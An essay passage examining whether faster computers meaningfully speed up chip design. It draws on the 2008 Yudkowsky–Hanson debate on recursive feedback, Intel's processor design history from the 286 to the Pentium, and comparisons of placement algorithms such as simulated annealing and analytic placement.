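If design tools only kept pace with growing chips, computers may still have done an enormous amount of work, all of it needed to design the larger chips. Eliezer Yudkowsky instead doubts that better computers made much difference. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, the 2008 post Tyler and Jed were commenting on, he accepted that computers help chip engineers. But he expected that giving the engineers far better computers would hardly change the pace of Moore's law, so he didn't count this as a strong feedback loop.

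### Bonds and compound interest

Yudkowsky begins with a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. The friend is persuaded to invest, buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and plans to spend the $500 as well. Total earnings after *t* years rise only from 100,000*t* dollars to 100,500*t*, a slightly steeper straight line, even though using earnings to raise future earnings sounds like feedback.

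To get compound interest, the friend has to keep putting the returns back in. Suppose the friend holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest. The holding, *y*, then grows according to

d*y*/d*t* = 0.8 × 0.05 × *y*

which gives *y* = 100,000 e^(0.04*t*), or about $332,000 after 30 years.

Yudkowsky tells these cases apart by imagining that the friend gets a $10,000 windfall and looking at what happens to later income. If the friend buys one $100 bond a year whatever happens, the windfall makes no lasting difference. If the friend invests half of any money found, income rises by $250 a year, and reinvesting some of that raises it further. A friend who reinvests only 0.1% of all earnings also has a feedback loop, but it is so weak that it would take a very long time to notice.

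In a debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether an office worker with modern computer tools was really only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that even a 50% gain would not be impressive if it happened only once. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can be run on its own code and may become 50% faster, but the gain stops there because the compiler is no better at finding further improvements.

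Yudkowsky also thought that people overestimate how much of their work a tool does. Someone who overestimates tenfold how much of writing is struggling with a typewriter will expect a 20% gain from a word processor and get 2%. Simulation is surely a larger part of chip design than typing is of writing, so the comparison probably understates the feedback. But someone still has to think of a design before a computer can simulate it.

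### Intel with computers from the wrong decade

For Moore's law, the equivalent of the $10,000 windfall is to change only the engineers' computers. How much would the pace of Moore's law have changed if Intel's engineers in 2008 could use only 1998-era computers, or if they had computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they could use the speed but couldn't learn how it was achieved?

Yudkowsky took the normal doubling time to be 18 months. He guessed that it would be 17 months with the 2018 machines and 19 with the old ones. Over ten years, the number of transistors on a chip would then grow 133-fold or 80-fold, respectively, instead of 102-fold. Someone who believed in a strong loop might expect the 2018 machines to make progress ten times as fast, with a doubling every 1.8 months until Intel caught up with 2018, but Yudkowsky thought that this was far too much.

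His reason was that, as far as he knew, neither the speed nor the price of computing limited how fast Intel's engineers could work. He guessed that Intel spent much less on computers than on salaries and factories. He had never worked there, and he invited anyone at Intel to correct him.

Low spending on computers would be good evidence only if Intel could have fixed a shortage of computing power by buying more or faster machines. A company that can save months this way will usually keep buying until new machines no longer save time. But if a job has to run on a single processor and nobody sells a faster one, the company can spend little on computers and still lose a lot of time waiting for the job to finish.

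### Old machines, clusters and new processes

A commenter called GenericThinker objected that engineers could not simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky answered that Intel could use slower machines or a cluster of them. He said Intel would spend more on computers, but he expected the cost to remain an insignificant part of its income.

The cost could have been large. Nallapa, Austin and colleagues (2009), in *High Performance Computing for Silicon Design*, reported that Intel had 65,000 servers for design work, 70% of all its servers. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a machine from ten years earlier is about a hundredth as fast, so matching those servers would take 6.5 million old ones. Even at $1,000 each, they would cost $6.5 billion. Intel would surely have dropped its less useful runs, and some of the 65,000 servers were probably several years old, so the actual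 cost would have been lower. But some jobs would have been hard to divide among old machines. About 6% of the design servers had between 128 gigabytes and a terabyte of memory each, far more than the few gigabytes that Yudkowsky had in mind.

Jed also objected to the clusters, because software for them was hard to write and change. Jed's main example was the critical path, the slowest route a signal takes through a chip, which limits the speed of the whole chip. Engineers find these paths and check their fixes by simulating the physics, and a more accurate simulation lets them leave smaller safety margins. Yudkowsky admitted he'd had no idea Intel depended so heavily on such simulations.

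He then asked Jed whether Moore's law would now slow down if Intel depended on single processors, which had stopped getting much faster. Jed thought it wouldn't, because programmers had learned to get almost proportional speedups from dozens of processors and sometimes hundreds. Another commenter found this suspicious, because parallel software would have had to improve at just the right rate for Moore's law to carry on as before. If it worked well, Intel could have spent more on it and got ahead of Moore's law, and if it worked badly, Moore's law should have faltered.

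Later events favor Yudkowsky's view. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he reports that growth in the speed of single processors broke down in 2004, but the number of transistors per square centimetre stayed on its old trend. The speed of a single processor therefore can't have been the main factor setting the pace of that trend. This doesn't rule out total computing power, since Intel kept adding processors.

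Phil Goetz raised a different objection. He was sure that the hard part was getting circuits to work reliably at 45 and 32 nanometres, and thought that once Intel could do that, it could probably get a faster chip by reusing the old design. Jed replied that shrinking a circuit moves its critical paths in ways that are hard to predict, so engineers have to simulate it again. But if manufacturing did limit the speed of progress, Yudkowsky's guess could be right even if designers spent most of their time waiting for computers.

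When Yudkowsky asked for a number, Jed guessed that computers from ten years ahead would let Intel go through a design cycle hundreds of times as fast. With an 18-month doubling time, those computers would be only about a hundred times as fast. Jed added that running design cycles at that rate would make little economic sense, because the manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, and nobody needs hundreds of versions of the same chip. Intel would instead have used the extra computing power to simulate more radical designs, such as chips without a central clock. With far less computing power, it would have been very cautious and brought out new designs much more slowly.

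Jed and Yudkowsky disagree less than it seems. Jed conservatively assumed that faster computers wouldn't speed up manufacturing at all. On that assumption, Moore's law in its original form, which is about the number of transistors on a chip, would barely speed up. The benefit would come from chips that do more with the same number of transistors.

### Hanson on loops that don't accelerate

Hanson complained about the word "recursive", which could mean either that growth accelerates or that several things each help the next one grow. A loop of the second kind need not produce accelerating growth. In the version of Kurzweil's equation with *a* = ½, for example, more knowledge always speeds up the search for knowledge, yet the percentage growth falls every year.

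Yudkowsky said he meant neither. He used "adding a recursion" to mean turning a process that follows *y* = *F*(*t*) into one that follows d*y*/d*t* = *F*(*y*), so that growth depends on what has already accumulated instead of on time. He agreed that such a process need not take off, and could stall for a billion years if *F* were flat. Hanson pointed out that the discussion of Intel was only about whether better computers help Intel make better computers, and contained no differential equations.

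Yudkowsky then asked whether much more or much less computing power would change Intel's progress tremendously or only fractionally. If the effect is small, something else has to explain why chips improved exponentially. He suggested that Intel might spend whatever it takes to improve its chips by a certain multiple each time, because that is what customers notice. Hanson asked where "fractional" ends and "tremendous" begins, and said he couldn't see how to draw that line in a realistic model.

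One way to quantify the feedback is to estimate how much faster progress becomes when computing power doubles. Yudkowsky guessed that machines about 100 times as fast would cut 18 months of progress to 17, a speedup of 6%, or a little under 1% per doubling if spread evenly. Jed guessed close to 100% per doubling for design alone. Hanson's question about where to draw the line remains open, but it hardly matters when the two guesses are so far apart.

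Hanson also thought that Intel had other ways to speed up or save money. Research labs trade off how many hours people work against their salary and experience, so a model that considers only workers' speed leaves out a lot. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson argued that dozens of factors behind growth have come and gone over the last few million years, but overall growth has sped up greatly, suddenly and lastingly only three times, so one more factor is unlikely to cause another such speedup. Hanson was writing about AIs that redesign their own minds, but the argument applies at least as well to chip design software, though it doesn't show how strong any particular factor is.

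### Engineers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky illustrated strong feedback by imagining that Intel's engineers and everyone else were software running on Intel's chips, and that their robots and instruments sped up along with them. He said this was not "the tiniest bit realistic", but it makes the mathematics simple.

In the ordinary world, he wrote Moore's law as

*s* = *R*(*t*) = e^*t*

where *s* is the speed of computers compared with today, *t* is calendar time and *R* is the research curve, which gives the speed reached after a certain amount of research. If speed doubles every 18 months, one unit of *t* is about 26 months.

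People think at a constant speed. The historical record therefore can't show whether chips improve with calendar time or with the time that engineers spend thinking and experimenting. The second is much more plausible, since the calendar does no research. Let *y* be the time that the engineers have experienced. Engineers on a computer of speed *s* live through *s* years for every calendar year, so d*y*/d*t* = *s*. The speed now depends on the time they have experienced, so *s* = *R*(*y*) = e^*y*, and

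d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*

Rearranging this gives e^(−*y*) d*y* = d*t*. Integrating both sides gives e^(−*y*) = *C* − *t*, and therefore

*y* = −ln(*C* − *t*)

where *C* is a constant that depends on the starting point. If *y* = 0 when *t* = 0, then *C* = 1 and the speed is *s* = 1/(1 − *t*). It becomes infinite at *t* = 1, after about 26 months. Yudkowsky later gave a rougher version in which the doublings take 18 months, then 9, then 4.5 and so on, for a total of 36 months. That is longer because the engineers speed up only at the end of each doubling.

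As far as physicists know, nothing can do an infinite amount of computation in a finite time, so *R* can't stay exponential forever. When *R* flattens, *s* stops rising and *y* grows linearly. Yudkowsky's example is a ten-year pause in Moore's law from 2020 to 2030. The simulated engineers would also need ten years of their own time to get past it. If they had started in 2008 at human speed, they would be running 256 times as fast by the time they reached the pause, so it would last two weeks on the calendar.

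Slow equipment could also hold them back. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that sensors and robotic hands tend to improve more slowly than computers, so fast-thinking researchers would soon be waiting for their experiments. He thought that thinking limits most research today more than equipment does, since most labs close overnight, whereas astronomers schedule every minute on a telescope. By that standard, chip design is a mixed case, because the engineers go home but the servers can keep running.

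Running the simulated engineers on chips from six doublings ahead would make their progress 64 times as fast in calendar time, even if they knew no more than before. Human engineers with even better chips would get their simulation results sooner but think at the same speed, so the doubling time would fall only from 18 months to 17, if Yudkowsky is right.

Kurzweil's basic model is closer to the case of the simulated engineers, because it assumes that doubling computing power doubles the rate at which knowledge grows. That would be reasonable if computers did the research, but as a description of Intel in 2008 it leaves out the people, whose speed hadn't changed.

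### How much time goes on waiting

The strength of the loop at a real company depends largely on how long its engineers wait for computers. The estimate for NVIDIA's Vera extends to any speedup. If computers hold up a project of length *T* for a fraction *f* of that time, and new ones are *s* times as fast, the project now takes

*T* × (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

If *f* is 30%, doubling the speed of the computers cuts the schedule by 15%, and even infinitely fast computers would cut it by only 30%. For a 24-month project, the first doubling saves 3.6 months, the next 1.8 and the one after that 0.9, and the schedule can't fall below 16.8 months however fast the computers get.

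By the same formula, slow computers can delay a project far more than fast ones can speed it up. The 24-month project takes 31.2 months at half the speed and 45.6 at a quarter. Designing a larger chip has the same effect as using a slower computer. If, as *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom* says, each generation of computers needs twice the computing power of the last to design in the same time, engineers whose computers double in speed never finish any sooner, but they would fall seriously behind without the new machines.

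Yudkowsky's two guesses also conflict, unless Intel could make up for slow computers by buying many more of them or by simulating less. If computers 100 times as fast save one month out of 18, the engineers were spending about a month waiting for their computers. On computers 100 times as slow, that month of waiting would become more than eight years. For the delay to be only one month, as he guesses, they must have spent only about seven hours waiting in 18 months. The argument about clusters therefore matters much more for the 1998 computers than for the 2018 ones.

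To find the real *f*, we would need to know when a computer held up a project. The total computing time isn't enough, because a run that finishes overnight may delay nobody, and an engineer waiting for one block can often work on another. We would also need to know how much of each wait was for the processor rather than for storage or a place in the queue, and whether the team used faster computers to finish earlier or to run more tests.

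Nallapa and colleagues reported that Intel ran more than 100,000 simulation jobs a week for each chip design, for several quarters. By 2025, Intel's engineers were running 308 million design jobs a week, each taking from a few seconds to several days, according to *IT@Intel Data Center Strategy* (Krishnapura, Achuthan and colleagues, 2025). Neither figure measures how long people spent waiting.

Intel's *High-Performance Computing For Silicon Design* gives a more useful figure for tape-out, which at Intel includes the heavy computing needed to prepare the masks. Tape-out took 25 days for the company's first 65-nanometre processor and 10 days for its first 45-nanometre one, after Intel had built a new computing system for the job. On a two-year project, the 15 days saved are about 2% of the schedule. The newer process needed more computing, so the saving on the same chip would probably have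 been larger. Any time saved earlier in the project, on synthesis, simulation and layout, would be additional.

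## Logic synthesis at Intel: faster machines and new methods

Intel's new computing system for tape-out saved 15 days at the very end of a project. The effect of faster machines on the years of work before that is easier to see in a series of similar chips whose designers later described how they had worked. *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel*, a 2010 retrospective by Pat Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, covers the company's processors from the 1970s onwards. Gelsinger had worked on the 286 and 386, managed the 486 and later became Intel's chief executive.

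| Processor | Year | Transistors | How the control logic got from RTL to layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 | 1982 | 134,000 | People drew most of the gates and the layout |
| 386 | 1985 | 275,000 | Software simplified much of the logic and laid it out |
| 486 | 1989 | 1.2 million | Software did the whole translation |
| Pentium | 1993 | 3.1 million | Software did the whole translation |

Control logic is the part of a processor that controls what the other parts do in each clock cycle. It is irregular and tedious to design by hand. The datapath, which does the arithmetic, mostly repeats one circuit for every bit, and people continued to draw it by hand throughout this period.

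The number of transistors grew 23-fold in 11 years, or about 33% a year. Gelsinger and colleagues say Intel couldn't have kept this up by hiring ever more engineers. They credit automation, stricter design methods and more computing power, of which only the last comes directly from better chips.

### How logic synthesis works

The biggest change was in the step from RTL to gates. On the 486, a system called RLS (short for "RTL to layout synthesis") performed this step for all the control logic.

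A compiler first translates the RTL into logical expressions. The system then separates the memory elements, which keep a value from one clock cycle to the next, from the combinational logic, whose outputs depend only on its present inputs. Each register in the RTL becomes a register in the circuit, according to the University of Washington's *Lecture Notes for Week 4*, so most of the work is on the combinational logic.

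Suppose one piece of that logic is

*f* = *ac* + *ad* + *bc* + *bd* + *abc*

Each letter is a signal that is either 0 or 1, *ac* means "*a* and *c*", and + means "or". The program first simplifies the expression. Whenever *abc* is 1, *ac* is 1 too, so the last term adds nothing and the program drops it. That leaves eight literals, where a literal is one appearance of a signal. The program then factors the expression, much as in school algebra:

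*f* = *ac* + *ad* + *bc* + *bd* = *a*(*c* + *d*) + *b*(*c* + *d*) = (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)

This expression has four literals and is 1 in exactly the same cases. Programs count literals because each one takes roughly two transistors in CMOS, the circuit type Intel adopted with the 386. Lecture slides from National Taiwan University call the count a "very crude measure", since area also depends on wiring and gate size.

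The last stage maps the expression onto standard cells. Before factoring, an obvious choice would be four two-input NAND cells feeding a four-input NAND cell, which takes 24 transistors. After factoring, three two-input NOR cells compute the same function with 12. If the library has a single cell for the inverse of (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*), that cell and an inverter need 10. The engineer can also ask for the shortest delay within an area limit instead of the smallest area, as EPFL's *Multiple-Level Logic Optimization* describes. After mapping, RLS reconnected the memory elements and passed the netlist to the layout software.

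Factoring saves much more on larger expressions. National Taiwan University extends the same pattern to *n* signals by multiplying *n*/2 brackets of two signals each. The factored form has *n* literals, and the multiplied-out form has (*n*/2) × 2^(*n*/2). With 20 signals, the factored form has 20 literals and the multiplied-out form has 10,240. With 40 signals, the counts are 40 and about 21 million. Few real circuits are this extreme, but a faster computer would hardly help a program that had to write out the long form, because each extra pair of signals more than doubles its length.

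Computing power matters more for how thoroughly the program searches. *Multi-level Minimization* (2003), a set of lecture slides, distinguishes algebraic methods from Boolean ones. Algebraic methods treat the expressions as ordinary polynomials. Boolean methods also use rules such as *aa* = *a*. They can find smaller circuits but usually take longer. RLS did its simplifying and factoring with MIS, a program from the University of California, Berkeley. *MIS*, the 1987 paper describing the program, says MIS included both fast algorithms and slower ones that gave better results. An engineer with a faster computer could use the slower ones more often.

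### Drawing the 286 by hand

Intel knew in the 1970s that it would need new design methods. In *VLSI Design Methodology*, Lattin (1979) expected chips with well over 100,000 transistors by 1982, and estimated that a 100,000-transistor chip would take 60 person-years of work with the methods of the time.

The 286 reached that size in 1982, when people still did most of the translation from RTL to gates. Engineers wrote the RTL in a general-purpose programming language. They then drew each block as gates and transistors, entered the drawings into a computer, simulated them and compared every signal with the RTL in every clock cycle. They had to make any later change in both the RTL and the drawings.

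This was already better than the method for the 8087, a maths coprocessor that Intel was designing in 1978. Its engineers had drawn the circuits first and then written a FORTRAN program to simulate them. The 286 also followed clocking rules that required every signal to settle before the clock moved on, so one group of engineers could check what the logic did while another checked whether it was fast enough. Neither change needed a faster computer.

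The engineers found most of the slow signal paths only in finished chips. They slowed the clock until everything worked, then sped it up again but left one pulse long, such as the 49th, to see which operation was failing. Other companies that made the 286 soon sped up their versions. In response to this competition, Intel wrote a program that looked for slow paths before manufacture.

### Borrowed software and a mainframe for the 386

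Work on the 386 began in late 1981 and took about four years. After two Intel managers visited Alberto Sangiovanni-Vincentelli's research group at Berkeley, the 386 team began using the university's software for simplifying logic and placing cells, and used it to replace many of the 286's small logic arrays with ordinary gates.

Intel had scheduled 50 person-years for the 386, and the project was falling behind when the team decided to automate part of the layout. *Reverse engineering standard cell logic in the Intel 386 processor* (Shirriff, 2024) reports that this let the team place and wire 2,254 gates in seven weeks, and that the chip was finished ahead of schedule. A Berkeley graduate student wrote the placement program, TimberWolf. One engineer said that managers would never have allowed it if they had known.

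Those gates contain a little over 10,000 transistors, about 4% of the chip. They must have been a much larger share of the layout work, because an engineer could draw one bit of the datapath and repeat it 32 times, while the control logic had few repeats. The transistor count therefore greatly understates the value of this automation.

Changes in manufacturing also helped. In the older NMOS circuits, a gate worked only if its transistors had the right relative sizes, so engineers sized each gate individually. CMOS gates are much less sensitive to these sizes, which made ready-made cells practical. Intel needed CMOS anyway because NMOS chips were using too much power. The 386 also had two layers of metal instead of one. Shirriff (2025) explains in *Unusual circuits in the Intel 386's standard cell logic* that software could then put horizontal wires on one layer and vertical wires on the other.

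The design team first used an IBM 370-168 mainframe, the only available machine that was big enough, and later an IBM 3081. Gelsinger and colleagues say that the 3081 gave engineers enough computing time to keep adjusting TimberWolf's settings and get better layouts. IBM had designed the 3081 with the help of System/370 computers, as Case and colleagues' list shows. The feedback loop therefore ran from IBM's mainframes to Intel's microprocessors.

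The machines were barely adequate. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Pat Gelsinger* (2019), Gelsinger recalled that many jobs needed far more memory than the computers had. As the 386 neared tape-out, the computers kept crashing, and Gelsinger, then about 23, told Intel's founders to fix them if they wanted the chip. Bell Labs had similar trouble with CRISP, a processor with 172,163 transistors. *Using CAD Tools in the Design of CRISP* lists limits on program size, file size and total computing time among the practical problems.

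Repeating the layout of the 386's cells took many hours on the mainframe, and this may have affected the chip itself. Shirriff found a single transistor between two columns of cells, where the layout software would not have put it. Shirriff guesses that somebody added it by hand to fix a bug without running the layout again.

### From RTL to layout on the 486

The 486 had more than four times as many transistors as the 386, and its designers could reuse less existing logic. The 386 had borrowed heavily from the 286's logic, while the 486 had a new pipeline, a built-in floating-point unit and Intel's first on-chip cache (a small, fast memory). Intel doubted that it could afford, find, train and manage a team of much more than 100 people, so it set out to design the control logic without any hand-drawn gates.

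Synthesis required a stricter design language, because a program couldn't reliably derive circuits from the language used for the earlier RTL. Intel's engineers wrote their own, called iHDL, which the company used until 2005. They also needed one cell library for the whole company. Agreeing on it was among the most political jobs at Intel, because every project team wanted its own cells.

Berkeley gave its software away. Gary Gannot, an Intel engineer, spent two years there sending new versions of MIS to the company's programmers in Haifa, who wrote the software that connected it to iHDL and produced the final netlist. Gene Hill, who ran microprocessor development, had considered a conservative plan in parallel in case the students' code proved unreliable. He decided against it and gave 15 open engineering positions to the group that built Intel's design tools.

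Gelsinger and colleagues attribute the success of RLS to CMOS, the design language and synthesis, and say that none of these would have transformed productivity without the others. They don't list faster computers, though synthesis could not have handled a chip this large without a lot of computing.

They also write of a "stunning acceleration" of the 486 project. A rough count of transistors per person-year doesn't show it:

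| Chip | Transistors | Person-years | Transistors per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattin's 1979 estimate | 100,000 | 60 | 1,700 |
| 386 | 275,000 | 50 (scheduled) | 5,500 |
| 486 | 1.2 million | 200 to 400 | 3,000 to 6,000 |

The 486 range of 200 to 400 person-years is an estimate. The team worked together for four years and grew to about 100 people, or 120 by Gelsinger's account to the Computer History Museum. The high end is 100 people working all four years, and the low end allows for a team that started small. Lattin's figure may also cover different work from the other two.

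The 386 comes out at about three times Lattin's figure, but the 486 is no better than the 386 and may be worse. The 486's cache makes its result even less favourable. At the usual six transistors per bit, the 8-kilobyte cache accounts for about 390,000 transistors, a third of the chip, and nearly all of them are in copies of one small circuit. The best explanation is that the rest of the 486 was much harder to design. Without RLS the team would presumably have needed many more people, but these numbers don't show how many more.

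### The Pentium, workstations and NetBatch

By the time of the Pentium, RLS handled the control logic well, and the slowest work was turning datapath diagrams into layout. Intel had given its layout designers a new editor that let them place symbols for circuit elements and have the software work out the exact shapes, but they kept drawing the shapes themselves. Basic training and some additional automation tripled their productivity within weeks. No new generation of computers arrived in those weeks, so this is an unusually clear example of a gain from methods alone.

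Intel moved its design work from mainframes to workstations late in the 486 project, and used workstations for the whole Pentium project. Its engineers were keen to develop the 486 on 386 machines and the Pentium on 486 machines. This is the most literal form of the feedback loop, although the 386 could have helped only with the later part of the 486 project.

Figures in Gelsinger's oral history give a rough idea of how much faster the new machines were. The 386 needed about four clock cycles per instruction, and the 486 needed 1.8 in early simulations. At the clock speeds of their first versions, 16 and 33 megahertz, the 386 ran about 4 million instructions a second and the 486 about 18 million, or 4.6 times as many. The Pentium had 2.6 times as many transistors as the 486. If a design program's running time grows as the 1.5th power of chip size, designing the Pentium took 4.2 times as much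 computing as designing the 486, which would have used up nearly all the extra speed.

Intel also got more out of the machines it had with NetBatch, a system that treated engineers' workstations around the world as one pool and ran jobs on those that were free. At night, a machine in California could run jobs for engineers in Israel. Shesha Krishnapura, whom Intel hired in 1991 to help develop NetBatch, still ran the company's design computing when EnterpriseTech published *Inside Intel's 610K Core EDA System* (2013).

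*High-End Workstation Compute Farms Using Windows NT* (Nimmagadda, LeVasseur and Zahir, 1999) describes how NetBatch worked. Every machine in a pool ran a small program that reported its load and free memory to a master computer. When an engineer submitted a job, the master put it in a queue, chose the next job by priority and each user's quota, and sent it to one of the least busy machines. On desktop computers, NetBatch also monitored the keyboard and mouse, and suspended the job when the owner came back. If the owner stayed, it could stop the job and restart it on another machine.

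One pool of more than 100 machines, each with two processors, ran over 25,000 jobs a week and kept the processors busy more than 80% of the time. That is roughly an hour of processor time per job. A single processor would have needed about three years to finish one week's jobs.

Some of this gain came from better use of old machines. If an engineer uses a workstation for 50 hours a week, running it for all 168 hours more than triples its computing without a faster chip. Some of the progress credited to "computing power" may therefore be due to scheduling software.

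Pooling suits simulation because thousands of tests can run separately, but it can't make one long job finish sooner. Krishnapura told EnterpriseTech that most design programs still ran on a single core in 2013, and that spreading a logic simulation over eight threads made it at most 2.3 times as fast. This supports Jed's point that a cluster is a poor substitute for a faster processor on some jobs.

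For the jobs that Intel could spread out, better chips kept providing more computing for the same money. Between 2009 and 2013, Intel expected the capacity of its design computers to grow about 3.5-fold while costs stayed roughly flat. The number of cores rose 2.3-fold, and each core did about 1.5 times as much design work. Engineers made good use of this capacity. The Parallel Workloads Archive's *Intel Netbatch* records 48.8 million jobs from just four pools in November 2012.

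### Older computers and the 386

Yudkowsky guessed that using computers from ten years earlier would have slowed Moore's law only slightly. The 386 project gives some reason to doubt this. The project's computing jobs were already too big for the machines, and a computer with much less memory might not have run them at all. If repeating the layout took ten hours, it would have taken about four days on a machine a tenth as fast and about six weeks on one a hundredth as fast. The team would probably have gone back to drawing more of the control logic by hand, and the project was already behind schedule when it turned to software.

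Later computers would have helped the same team much less. Placing and wiring the gates took seven weeks of a four-year project, so instant layout would have shortened the project by at most 3%. Part of those seven weeks was also human work, because engineers had to adjust cells that were too slow and try again. Faster simulation and fewer crashes would have saved more time, but nobody recorded how much.

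Faster machines would have done even less for the 286, because people translated its RTL into gates by hand. Synthesis moved more of the work onto computers, so faster machines could speed it up. New methods and faster machines each made the other more valuable, so it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the gain.

This may be why Gelsinger and colleagues emphasise new methods in the 1980s but credit computing power with a "very significant productivity gain" since the 1990s. The basic design flow stayed the same from the 486 onwards while the computers kept improving. The Pentium is therefore the closest this history comes to a test of faster machines with unchanged methods. It had 2.6 times as many transistors as the 486 and came out four years later, the same interval as between the 386 and the 486.

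It isn't a clean test, because Intel also trained its layout designers and began to compare diagrams with the RTL mathematically, which replaced many simulation runs. The four authors, who admit that their memories may be wrong, had all worked on Intel's chips or design tools. If this biased them, it was probably towards the methods they had built, so their praise for computing power deserves some weight. But they don't measure the gain or say how many people designed the Pentium, so "very significant" could mean 20% or a factor of five.

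## Placement and routing: more computing power or better algorithms

The effects of better algorithms and faster computers are easier to separate in placement than in Intel's history, because researchers can lay out the same circuit with an old method and a new one on similar computers.

### Why programs settle for a good layout

There are about 5 × 10¹⁵⁷ ways to place 98 components on a 10 × 10 grid. A modern chip has millions of cells, so it has vastly more possible layouts.

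Nobody can test every possible placement, and neither faster computers nor cleverer exact methods help enough to make finding the best one practical. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) describes even the placement of a chip's largest blocks as NP-hard. For such problems, the running time of every known exact method can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If each extra component doubles the work, a computer 1,000 times as fast can place only about ten more components in the same time.

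Since programs aim for a good layout rather than the best one, engineers must decide what "good" means. Short wires carry signals sooner, but the layout with the shortest wires may put more of them in one area than can fit. Placement programs therefore minimise a score that combines wire length with a penalty for crowding. The wire length has to be estimated, because placement happens before the wires are routed. A common method is to draw the smallest rectangle around each group of pins that a wire must connect, then add up half the perimeter of each rectangle.

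### Simulated annealing at IBM

The simplest approach is to swap two components, keep the swap if it improves the layout, and stop when no single swap helps. This usually produces a mediocre layout that a series of swaps could still improve if the program temporarily accepted worse layouts.

Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, borrowed a way out from physics. A melted material that cools slowly can form a nearly perfect crystal, while one that cools quickly freezes with many defects. Keeping only the swaps that lower the cost is like cooling the material instantly. Their program instead accepts some bad swaps, and accepts fewer of them as a number called the temperature, *T*, falls. It always keeps a swap that lowers the cost. If a swap raises the cost by *D*, the program keeps it with probability

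e^(−*D*/*T*)

At *T* = 10, the program accepts a swap that raises the cost by 10 with probability e^(−1), or about 0.37. At *T* = 2, the probability falls to e^(−5), or about one in 150. Components move almost freely at first, then related ones gather into groups, and at low temperatures the program only adjusts details. The Cornell students' small placement program works in much the same way.

The three IBM researchers tried this on parts of two of the company's designs. The first was a single-chip "370 microprocessor" with about 5,000 gates, which they divided between two chips. Every signal that crosses from one chip to the other needs a pin on both, so fewer crossings are better. The simpler method, which kept only improvements, gave chips with about 700 pins, while annealing gave chips with 353 and 321. Several runs of the simpler method all ended between 677 and 730 pins, so using a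 faster computer to repeat it more often would have closed very little of the difference.

The second design was a ceramic module from the IBM 3081, the mainframe that Intel later used to design the 386. The module held 98 chips on a 10 × 10 grid. An older IBM 3033 tried 250,000 swaps in 12 minutes and found a layout with about 10% less estimated wire than IBM's original. Peak wire crowding was about 30% lower.

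The 3081 already had a layout, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues don't say that IBM ever used the new one, so this may not be an example of the feedback loop, even though one mainframe laid out part of its successor. The comparison with IBM's designers is also a little unfair, because the measure the program minimized didn't include timing. The designers had probably crowded the middle of the module on purpose, to keep the chips with the tightest timing close to many others.

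They then applied annealing to routing on the same module. Routing programs usually dealt with one wire at a time, so they gave the early wires the best paths without accounting for later ones. Annealing can reroute any wire at any stage. When the program chose L-shaped routes at random, the busiest links carried 173 wires in one direction and 143 in the other. After annealing with slightly more flexible routes, they carried 105 and 96.

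The method deserves most of the credit here. Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues had published the acceptance rule in 1953, for simulating atoms. A computer with a hundredth of the 3033's speed could have placed the 98 chips in 20 hours, so engineers could have done this years earlier if somebody had thought of it.

Annealing does benefit from a faster computer, because slower cooling usually produces a better layout. But Kirkpatrick and colleagues expected the benefit to run out. They compared circuits to disordered magnets, which have many states with nearly the lowest possible energy. If circuits are similar, many layouts are almost as good as the best one, and finding the best isn't worth much computing.

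Simulated annealing spread quickly. The annealing program TimberWolf placed the 386's standard cells, and Swartz writes in *Placement Using Simulated Annealing* that engineers have since applied the technique successfully to partitioning, placement and routing.

### Analytic placement and graphics processors

An annealing program learns about one move at a time. Analytic placement treats the position of every cell as a pair of continuous coordinates and writes the cost as a smooth function of all of them:

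cost = wire length + *λ* × crowding

Here *λ* sets how much crowding matters. The program calculates the slope of this function, which shows how its value would change if each cell moved slightly in any direction. It can then move all the cells at once, each by a small amount, to reduce that value. The academic program RePlAce treats cells as electric charges, which repel each other and so spread out where they are too dense. At the end, software shifts the cells into legal positions.

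Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego compared RePlAce with annealing on several public designs. They first posted their study in 2023, and a journal accepted a much expanded version in December 2025. One design, BlackParrot, is a four-core processor with roughly 700,000 to 800,000 standard cells and 220 macros, which are large blocks such as memories. In a 45-nanometre version, annealing took 11.2 hours on 80 processor threads, or 896 CPU-hours. RePlAce took 19 minutes on one thread, about 1/2,900 of the computing time, and the finished chip had 7% less wire.

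If computing power doubles every two years, a 2,900-fold gain from hardware takes about 23 years. This comparison overstates the advantage of the analytic method, RePlAce, because annealing was minimising a mixture of wire length and crowding and did better on that mixture. On Ariane, a much smaller processor, RePlAce's layouts had 3 to 29% more wire than annealing's. But on both larger designs, in all three manufacturing technologies, RePlAce gave shorter wires with a tiny fraction of the computing.

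Analytic placement also suits graphics processors, which do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. DREAMPlace runs it on them using software made for deep learning. This works because training a neural network is mathematically similar to placement. Both adjust millions of numbers, weights in one case and coordinates in the other, to reduce a single quantity. Because DREAMPlace keeps the analytic approach and changes the machine, most of its gain in speed should count as a gain from hardware, though getting it required rewriting the software. The deep-learning tools came from people who weren't trying to design chips, which is the kind of indirect benefit that Tyler had in mind.

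RePlAce needed 19 minutes for BlackParrot and 53 for a design with more than 2.5 million cells, so a graphics processor, however fast, couldn't save more than that per run. Detailed routing of a large block, by comparison, can take days. Faster placement matters more to a team that wants to run it hundreds of times, or on much bigger blocks.

The commercial tools have also improved. Kahng, Lee and Li (2016), in *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology*, ran versions of one place-and-route tool from 2010 to 2015 on the same three small designs at 45 nanometres. The 2010 version produced layouts with 13% more wire and 9% more power than the 2015 version, and took 31% longer. Software progress on these designs was therefore slow, about 2.5% a year for wire length. But on one of the designs at 28 nanometres, the 2010 and 2012 versions left more than 5,000 violations of the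 factory's rules, so neither produced a usable layout. A company moving to that process would have needed newer software, however fast its computers were.

### Noisy tools and parallel runs

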